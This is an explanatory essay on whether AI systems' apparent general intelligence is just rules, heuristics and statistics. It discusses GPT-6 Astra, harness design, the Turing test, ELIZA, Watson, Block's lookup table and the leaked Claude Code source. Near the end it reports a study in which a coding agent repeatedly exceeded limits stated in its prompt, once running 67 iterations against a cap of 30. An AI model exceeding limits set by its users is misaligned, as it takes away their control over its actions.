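# Whether the apparent general intelligence of AI systems is a combination of rules, heuristics and statistical models

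## What is a deployed AI system made of, and what is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, rather than one job such as playing chess. Current AI systems write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, and some people say this is already general intelligence. Others hold the deflationary view that rules written by programmers, rules of thumb a neural network learned in training, and statistical prediction fully explain this behavior, and that none of it shows a general capacity. People who disagree about this often have different parts of the same product in mind, so the argument is hard to follow without knowing those parts.

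### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a marketing term himself.

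Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived." TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, but added that this doesn't make the claim false. Huang's view also didn't depend on Astra, since Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, had reported that he said the same in March.

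The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions." On launch day, however, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive and probably a real advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI had featured this test, but the foundation behind it was also cautious. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result meaningful progress toward generalization while "not claiming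 that it is AGI."

Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold. But the deflationary view is a claim about how the systems work, so people can check it by examining them.

### The model

A product like ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

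Developers train the network in stages. During pretraining, they feed it text and code, often trillions of words, and score its prediction of each token. The usual penalty is −log P(next token | the tokens before it). If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. An optimization program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing any text plausibly but poor at following instructions.

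Developers turn the base model into something people can use by training it further, first on examples of requests with good responses and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human raters (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*) or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train recent models to write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that precedes the answer and improves results on problems with many steps. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but Greg Brockman would not discuss its architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and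 Alignment*.

"It only predicts the next word" is an outdated description of how these models are trained. A model that has gone through reinforcement learning still produces one token at a time, but its developers have trained it partly to get the answer right.

### The harness

A model by itself turns text into more text and can't, for example, open a file. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions like that. It puts a system prompt, a standing block of instructions, before whatever the user types. It also provides tools, which are programs for searching files, running code or operating a browser, and runs the control loop that calls the model repeatedly until the job ends.

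The harness also handles memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and its weights don't change during ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two ways of handling memory in Codex, the company's coding agent. The older method, compaction, replaces the session so far with a summary when the window fills up, and the summary can leave out details about why an earlier fix failed. In the newer method, Astra keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and the old windows stay searchable.

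Deployed systems also include filters and checkers. Codex has an Auto-review step that can deny an action, and OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) over Astra's reasoning and actions to stop anything that looks unauthorized. These classifiers are usually trained networks themselves, and the model wrote the notes in Codex's memory. The division between model and harness therefore doesn't exactly match the division between what machines learned and what programmers wrote.

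Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system adapts, it is a detail whether it stores what it learns in its weights or on a scratchpad. Someone who asks about the model alone will not accept that, and may see the scratchpad as a substitute for memory. That person and Brockman will disagree about Astra even if they agree on every fact.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent. A test is a short program that runs another piece of code and checks the result. This one checks that a shop's code takes 10 percent off a $50 price and returns $45, but the code returns $40. The example follows the loop described in *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the software behind Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

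The harness joins the system prompt, a description of each tool and the programmer's four words into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool for running tests. The harness recognizes the format, checks that the user has permitted the action, runs the tests and adds the result to the text. The test expected 45 and got 40. On the next pass the model outputs a call to search the project for the discount function, and then a call to open the file. The code subtracts 10 dollars instead of 10 percent. The model outputs a corrected line and the harness writes it to disk. The model outputs another call to run the tests, and they pass. It then outputs a sentence for the programmer with no tool call in it, so the harness ends the loop.

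Anthropic calls each pass a turn. Listing some files might take two or three turns, while a complex job can chain dozens of tool calls.

Nothing in the harness is specific to discounts, and the same loop would work for a broken login page. The model produced both the diagnosis and the repair. But without the harness, it would have had no file to work on and no sign that the repair was right. The test, which a person wrote, also contributed by checking an edit that had only been plausible.

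### Rules, heuristics, statistical models and general procedures

People use these four terms loosely, and the dispute depends on keeping them apart.

- A rule is an explicit instruction that a programmer wrote. Example: if the output contains a tool call, run the tool.
- A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works on a limited set of cases and can fail outside them. Example: make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which is fine for "the key is" and wrong for "the keys to the cabinet are."
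- A statistical model is a set of numbers, fitted to data, that yields probabilities. Example: the high probability of "be" after "To be or not to."
- A general procedure is one method that works in the same way for every input of a kind. Example: column addition, with carrying, for numbers of any length.

A statistical model can contain heuristics or general procedures. The word "statistical" describes where the model's numbers came from and what it outputs, but not how it computes that output. A network that completes "274 + 391 =" would be a statistical model whether it used many heuristics about digits or carried. Millière and Buckner separate the two kinds of method using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" depends on that particular content, while inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are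 about.

Interpolation is prediction for cases surrounded by similar training examples, while extrapolation is prediction for cases with few or no similar examples. Suppose a network has been trained only on sums of numbers with up to three digits. It may never have been trained on 274 + 391, but its training included many similar sums, so a correct answer is interpolation. Adding two forty-digit numbers is extrapolation, because no sum in the training data is similar. There is no particular reason to expect heuristics for small sums to work on such large numbers, but carrying digits should still work, so success far from the training data is evidence that the network uses a general procedure.

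Whether an answer counts as interpolation depends on how one measures its similarity to the training data, and skeptics seldom say which measure they are using. The forty-digit sum is far longer than any in training, but working it out column by column takes only steps that appeared there thousands of times.

### Three forms of the deflationary view

The first form attributes the generality to the hand-written software and treats the model as a fairly dumb component. It is hard to find anyone who defends this outright. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* comes closest, but it is about a single score. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it has written, its best score was 62.7%. The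 software therefore made a large difference, and the leaked source code of Claude Code shows how much software of this kind a commercial agent can involve.

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed can refute the software form of the claim. In the standard harness, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and its successor scored 62.7%. Because both used the same harness, the improvement came from the model, at least on these games. Nobody disputes the milder claim that good software gets a lot more out of a model.

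Other skeptics expect to find only a "bag of heuristics" inside the model, many separate rules of thumb that together produce an answer. The phrase comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Millière and Buckner cite 2024 work by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and colleagues on a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network appeared to track the board with a large collection of local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method. For the deflationary view to be right, the same must be true of models like Astra, which this study did not test.

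One general procedure inside such a model would refute the heuristics form as stated. To show that one exists, researchers would have to find the circuit (the part of the network that causes the behavior), change its activity and see the output change as predicted, whatever the subject matter. Researchers have done this in small networks. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Wu and colleagues trained one to look up variables in short programs, where the value of one variable may be the name of another. The network relied on shallow heuristics early in training, but later developed a mechanism that followed the chain of assignments regardless of which variables were in it. The evidence from language models is less clear. Kim and colleagues found a circuit for syllogisms that doesn't depend on content, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid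 conclusion sounds false. Findings like these count against the claim that models use only heuristics, but whether they use mostly heuristics is still open.

The interpolation form holds that a model succeeds only near its training examples, whatever it does internally. An earlier, cruder version was that models recite what they have memorized, like the machine in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, which converses by looking up every reply in a giant table. Millière and Buckner reject the cruder version because language models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. They take the interpolation form more seriously because small changes in the wording or structure of a task have often made performance collapse.

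Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, come close to this view. They describe current systems as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation that is brittle outside curated tests, and they attribute the solution of some open mathematical problems to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. OpenAI has reported a result that is harder to explain this way. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Perhaps this was recombination too, but then the word would also describe much of what mathematicians do.

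Reliable success on tasks outside what the training data covers would refute the interpolation form of the claim. Researchers can test this with small models because they control the training data. According to Millière and Buckner, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still got agreement right in new sentences with many words in between. Outsiders don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so they have to rely on newly made tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize keeps out of its public set. A defender of the claim can still reply that the new tasks were closer to the old ones than they looked, so no result will count against the claim unless the defender settles on a measure of similarity beforehand.

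### From the parts to the capacity

Even if one of the three forms is right about a system's parts, it doesn't follow that the system lacks general capacity. That conclusion needs a second premise, usually left unargued, that nothing with such parts could have general capacity. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat these two claims as one in their subtitle, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence." In support, they cite pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and correctly sorted pictures they had never seen, though nobody credits the pigeons with flexible reasoning. The example shows that good performance can come from a limited process, but not that statistical approximation is always a limited process. Their better evidence is of models that perform worse when conditions shift slightly, or that give confident verdicts on news sources where human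 raters hold back. If current systems still behave this way, it counts against their generality whatever they are made of.

Millière and Buckner call one common form of this inference the redescription fallacy: developers pretrained the model to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all it does, so it can't reason. The argument leaves out later training and wrongly treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann also object to ruling out machine cognition because the training objective is simple. None of this shows that any model has general capacity. Design does sometimes set limits, and complexity theory gives provable bounds on what a transformer, the standard type of language model, can compute under given constraints. But anyone who argues from such limits has to specify a task the model can't do, and saying "it's just statistics" doesn't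 specify one.

General capacity can be defined as the ability to handle kinds of task that a system was not built or trained for. Formal definitions and tests exist, but this definition is enough to separate the positions. General capacity comes in degrees, and it can belong to the model alone or to the model with its harness, so anyone claiming it has to specify which. This definition is less demanding than most uses of "AGI." ARC Prize reserves that term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

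Generality is also separate from skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on that basis that AGI arrived years ago, when models began doing things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. One can accept Agüera y Arcas's point about generality and still think Huang was wrong in September.

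Consciousness is a different question from general capacity. Agüera y Arcas complains in the same article that many people who say "AGI" are really asking whether the system is conscious or has a soul. General capacity concerns what a system can do with a task that is new to it, and a system might do that very well without having any experiences.

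## Can behaviour alone show general intelligence?

General capacity is an ability to do things, so the natural way to look for it is to watch what a system does. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind, which is based on conversation, decades before any machine could seriously attempt it.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. He started from a parlor game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the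 Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

Turing's test assesses general ability because the interrogator chooses the subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. He considered passing sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures belong only to the prediction, though people often quote them as the pass mark.

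Language models can now pass common versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. In a later round of fifteen-minute games, they chose GPT-5 in 59%. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and tested the still older GPT-4, which only one participant misidentified. Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the earlier passes. The fifteen-minute games count somewhat against that, though they used newer models and still had a limit. Results also depend on the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a pass in Finnish, stresses that outcomes "are not properties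 of models alone."

It is less clear what passing the Turing test is evidence of. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and their data support this. A stricter interrogator could ask harder questions, but two older systems show that good answers can mislead in more than one way.

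### ELIZA and Watson

ELIZA was a 1960s chat program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping that it would then no longer seem magical. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords and uses the highest-ranking one it finds. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces and rules that combine some of those pieces with stock words. For "It seems that you hate me," one template finds "you" and "me" and isolates the words between them, and its rule produces "What makes you think I hate you." If there is no keyword, the program prints a remark that would fit almost anywhere or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

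ELIZA's role as a therapist hid how simple the program was. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum saw that users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so supplied the knowledge and insight themselves. The program fails when a sentence matches the wording of a template but not its intended meaning. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, a template changes "I am" plus any words into "How long have you been" plus the same words. This works for "I am very unhappy these days," but "I am leaving tomorrow" becomes "How long have you been leaving tomorrow?"

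Longer conversations also make a simple chatbot easier to detect. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check on their judges, and paid online participants took it for the human in 27% of the five-minute games but only 17% of the fifteen-minute ones. Some of those fooled thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Across all the five-minute games, ELIZA did about as well as the far more capable GPT-4o when GPT-4o had only minimal instructions, so the judges in those games weren't responding to general capacity.

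IBM's Watson was a much more serious piece of engineering. David Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls almost four years of work before Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in January 2011. According to slides from IBM Research (2010), Watson analyzed the question, searched its sources and generated many candidate answers. It then gathered evidence for each candidate and scored that evidence with more than 100 separate methods. One kind of evidence was how often texts describe a candidate as the right type of thing, such as Aachen as a city. Finally, trained models weighed the scores, combined them into a confidence for each candidate and ranked the candidates. For one question, Watson produced hundreds of candidates and hundreds of thousands of scores in about two seconds on 2,880 processor cores, according to another set of slides from IBM Research (2010).

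Watson combined the scores from its different methods, giving some more weight than others. This made it robust to a mistake by any one method, but it also meant that the others could outweigh the one that was right. An answer of the wrong type could win if it scored well enough on everything else. Watson could choose only among candidates that its search had found, and its output was a short answer with a confidence score. That design gave it no way to discuss the match afterwards or learn a card game.

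Adapting Watson even to other kinds of question answering would have taken more work. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, hoped the technology would support professionals in fields such as health care and compliance. But they noted that popularity is a weaker sign of relevance inside a business, and that finding every relevant item can matter as much there as avoiding wrong ones. The scores and weights used for a quiz may therefore not be suitable for a hospital.

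Unlike ELIZA, Watson really had the ability it appeared to have. A broad quiz is a reasonable guide to a person's other abilities, because people who do well at one also tend to be able to hold a conversation, read a contract and pick up a new game. There was no reason to expect these abilities to go together in Watson, so it was a mistake to credit it with everything else a human champion can do.

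### Block's lookup table

A patient interrogator would expose ELIZA in minutes, and Watson with the first question that had no short answer. But in 1981 Ned Block argued that making Turing's test harder could never be enough to fix it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block strengthens the behaviourist view of intelligence before attacking it. He drops the human judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced, and considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be." He also grants that someone could define "sensible" without begging the question.

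1. Fix the length of the test at, say, one hour. The number of different strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which at least one party replies sensibly throughout. There are finitely many of those as well, so a very large team with unlimited time could list them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.
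3. Put the list in a machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types, so it meets the definition of intelligence.
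5. All the machine does is search a list, and any clever pun it prints is one that a programmer thought of. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster."
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

An obvious objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead suggested counting sensible replies as intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially. Block thinks this concedes his point, and he seems right, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine.

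Block's argument refutes only a definition of intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. A test that fails as a definition can still be excellent evidence of intelligence, just as a thermometer is useful for detecting fever even though hot tea can raise its reading. Block doesn't argue that machines can't be intelligent. He expects that an intelligent machine would have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he says its intelligence would then be its own and not its programmers'. He doesn't require those mechanisms to resemble ours, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

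Block thinks the table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but he admits that he can't say much about what that richness is. This limits how much his argument can support the deflationary view. A skeptic who compares a language model to Block's machine has to show that the model also lacks this richness, and the argument doesn't provide a way to check.

### The reply from size

Could a language model be such a table? With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is a realistic size, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible messages of 20 tokens, or about one sentence.

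In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits of information. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to write out the strings. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 of the strings.

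Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. Morris and colleagues measured models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a commercial model is an extrapolation. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because a parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

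A model with a trillion parameters would hold about 3.6 trillion bits. Even on the very generous assumption that each table entry took one bit, the model would have room for only about 3.6 × 10¹² entries. A complete table of one-sentence messages needs 10⁹⁴, roughly 10⁸¹ times as many. Using the ceiling of 16 bits per parameter would increase the model's capacity less than fivefold.

Even a table of only the sensible strings, which are a tiny fraction of the total, would soon be too large, because their number also multiplies with every token. If just 10 of the 50,000 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings of 20 tokens, still about 30 million times too many. If only three could, the table would fit at 20 tokens but not at 27. The same problem arises for a whole conversation. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words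 and supposes that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

The interrogator may type anything, sensible or not, and the table must contain a sensible reply to it. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most successful interrogators included those who typed nonsense words or struck keys at random.

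None of this refutes Block's argument, which requires only that his machine be logically possible. He even imagined a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes might fit inside a head. But the same points do show that actual language models don't work like his machine, since they can't even store all the text they learn from. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000, and text can't be compressed nearly that much.

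When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models shifted from memorizing individual passages to learning reusable patterns once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Models trained on the largest datasets, with duplicates removed, completed passages from training no more often than passages they had never trained on. Language models do memorize some sequences word for word, as Millière and Buckner note, so a particular answer may come from memory, but most answers can't.

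### Small programs can be shallow too

A model that isn't a table may still not have worked out general procedures. ELIZA stored no conversations, and its template for "I am" could accept an unlimited number of sentences that nobody had typed before. It was far smaller than any table that could do the same job, yet it had no general capacity. The reusable patterns that Morris and colleagues describe as generalization could also be heuristics. Making a verb agree with the nearest noun, for example, is a reusable pattern that takes almost no space and gives an answer for every sentence, though some of those answers are wrong.

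Block saw this possibility and, near the end of his discussion of size, suggests a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations "plus a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since real people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. He accepts that the tricks would only postpone the explosion in size, but thinks they might do so for long enough to get through a test of ordinary length. This hybrid is closer than the giant table to what today's skeptics have in mind, and the numbers above don't rule it out.

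Limited storage also constrains the heuristics a system can use. If the system is to handle a wide range of new problems, each heuristic must cover many cases, and the more cases it covers correctly, the closer it comes to a general procedure. But how far a given model has gone in that direction is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting possible strings.

### Performance and competence

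Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models and treat good performance as evidence of competence, though later findings can overturn that conclusion. Bad performance does not always show a lack of competence either.

Block gives an example of right answers for the wrong reasons. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second in one game and first in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. He plays brilliantly but needs to know almost nothing about chess. A language model may do something similar if its training data included a test's questions and answers. It can also rely on a superficial feature of the questions, such as the longest option in a multiple-choice test usually being correct.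 A model that relies on this pattern will score well whether or not it can solve the problems, but will do badly once someone rewrites the options to equal length. The standard check for such shortcuts is to alter the problems.

In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but the error need not mean that the witness can't add. A person might make this mistake, and so might a machine that can add perfectly but is trying to pass for a person. Block had cases like this in mind when he defined the view he opposed in terms of a capacity to reply sensibly. A person who is paralyzed, or a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interest, may have that capacity and never show it.

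GPT-4.5's success rate at passing as human fell from 73% to 36% without instructions to play an introverted young person. The model was the same, so the lower score understated how well it could imitate a human. But the instructions also helped by telling the model what sort of person to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that such models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. The lower score reflected this second ability fairly accurately.

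The same ambiguity affects GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it scored far higher with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning. The lower score may understate the model's ability to work out the rules of a new game. But if the test is also meant to measure how well the model keeps track of its own earlier reasoning, the higher score includes help from the harness.

This distinction is easy to abuse. If a defender can blame every failure on some obstacle and a skeptic can attribute every success to some shortcut, no behavior counts as evidence. Both should have to name the obstacle or shortcut and test for it. Removing a real obstacle should raise the score, as the instructions did for GPT-4.5, and blocking a shortcut the model used should lower it. Such tests can rule out many shortcuts, but only ones somebody has thought of, which is a good reason to examine the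 inside of the model as well.

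## How much of the work is done by the software around the model?

The harness is the easiest part of a deployed system to examine, because it is ordinary code that a programmer can read. Anthropic kept Claude Code's source code private until accidentally publishing it at the end of March 2026. Marcus then cited the code as proof that the best AI products no longer rely on language models alone.

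### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic normally scrambles the code in the Claude Code package that programmers download, but one release included a source map, a file that lets anyone recover the original code. Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, reported roughly 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines. The model's weights were not among them. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer and sends text to a model hosted elsewhere, so someone who copied all the code would still have needed a model for the program to fix bugs.

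*Inside Claude Code*, an analysis of the whole source tree, finds that the central loop is in query.ts, a file of 1,729 lines. The loop calls the model and runs its tools until the job ends. Most of the other code supports this loop by defining 48 tools, checking permissions, logging the user in, retrying after network failures and summarizing conversations that have become too long.

Noles concluded from the leak that in a coding agent "the hard part is everything around the model." That may well be true of the engineering, but the number of lines of code shows only where programmers spent their effort. A login system, for example, can take months to build without helping the agent find a bug.

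### Marcus's argument from print.ts

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus drew a stronger conclusion. He argues that Claude Code works so well because it is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbolic programs or rules, and not because of scaling, which means training larger models on more data. His evidence is "a 3,167 line kernel called print.ts," which he describes as largely a big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. Marcus says that although language models are supposed to be good at pattern matching, Anthropic wrote rules in the style of classical AI when it really needed to get its patterns right, because a language model is too erratic.

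The numbers are real, but *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a very critical article about the quality of the leaked code, attributes them to a single function inside print.ts, which has about 4,400 lines in total. The file also isn't the kernel, the core that everything else depends on. It is named after the option "--print," which, according to Anthropic's documentation, runs Claude Code in non-interactive mode so that scripts and other programs can use it. A programmer who opens Claude Code and starts typing gets a different interface. Both routes lead to the loop in query.ts, as 0xlumos also found in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, so if any file is the kernel, it is query.ts.

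*The Snake That Ate Itself* repeats one programmer's list of what the long function does. It handles keyboard interrupts, rate limits, logins to Amazon's cloud, plugins, switching between models and recovery from interrupted turns. The function does match patterns, but they are mostly types of message. For example, it stops the current turn if the message is an interrupt, and changes models if the message is a request to do so. In the earlier example of the shop that took $10 off instead of 10 percent, code like this could have passed on the request and returned the result, but it contains nothing about discounts or what makes a program wrong.

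The leak also contains a better example for Marcus. To detect frustration, Claude Code uses a hand-written rule that searches the user's message for words such as "horrible" and "awful", although a language model could do this job. The rule's defenders say the reason was speed and cost, not that the model would have got it wrong.

Marcus is right that Claude Code is neurosymbolic in his sense, but he applies the word to any system in which a model calls code, which includes every agent with a harness. The leaked source code can't show that the symbolic part is what made Claude Code better. Showing that would require experiments that change the harness while keeping the model the same, and others that change the model while keeping the harness the same.

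It is also unclear whether people or a language model wrote the rules. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to it in the previous thirty days, and in March 2026 that it had written 100% of its own code. *The Snake That Ate Itself* points out that Anthropic never defined how it measured this. If the statements are even roughly true, a language model wrote many of the if-then branches that Marcus credits to the symbolic AI tradition.

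### What control code contributes

The main reply to Marcus is that control code doesn't contain an account of how to do the task. ELIZA's rules determined the words of every reply, so anyone who had read the rules could explain each reply. The rules in a coding harness determine when the model runs, what it can see and what it may change. These rules are the same whether the agent is fixing a discount or a login page, so they can't explain how it found the fault in either.

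*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, the software around a model, including a leaked copy of Claude Code. The largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million lines. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines, with a loop, one tool (the command line), a list of past messages and two limits. Its developers reported a score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real problems in published software, against 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These scores come from different models at different times, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they show that a hundred lines of control code can be enough for a model to score well. According to the paper, most of the code in the larger harnesses serves other purposes, such as safety and user experience. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code,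 for example, is for its terminal, web and desktop programs and similar client software.

In most of these agents, the model also decides what to do next. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists nine, including Codex and mini-SWE-agent, in which the model selects the tools and directs the search through the code. In Agentless, a system cited by Barbaste and colleagues, programmers instead fixed the order of work in advance: locate the fault, repair it, check the repair. It was competitive with freer agents on a smaller version of the same test. So for some repairs a person can plan the steps beforehand, although the model still has to find the fault and write the new code.

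Marcus has a stronger case on reliability. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar loops in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One system enforced its limits in software. The other, built on Claude Code, only stated them in the prompt, and its writing agent often exceeded them, once running 67 iterations when the limit was 30. If something must happen every time, it is safer to enforce it with a rule in software. But a limit on iterations contains no information about how to write the code.

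Other kinds of control code do improve results. Barbaste and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues started with a harness about as simple as mini-SWE-agent and had software improve it automatically, reaching 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from better tools, long-term memory and intermediate processing steps, not from changes to the system prompt alone. ARC-AGI-3 makes it easier to measure how much a harness can add on unfamiliar tasks, because its makers and OpenAI have both run the same models under different harnesses.

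### How ARC-AGI-3 works

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, though many games allow only some of these. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

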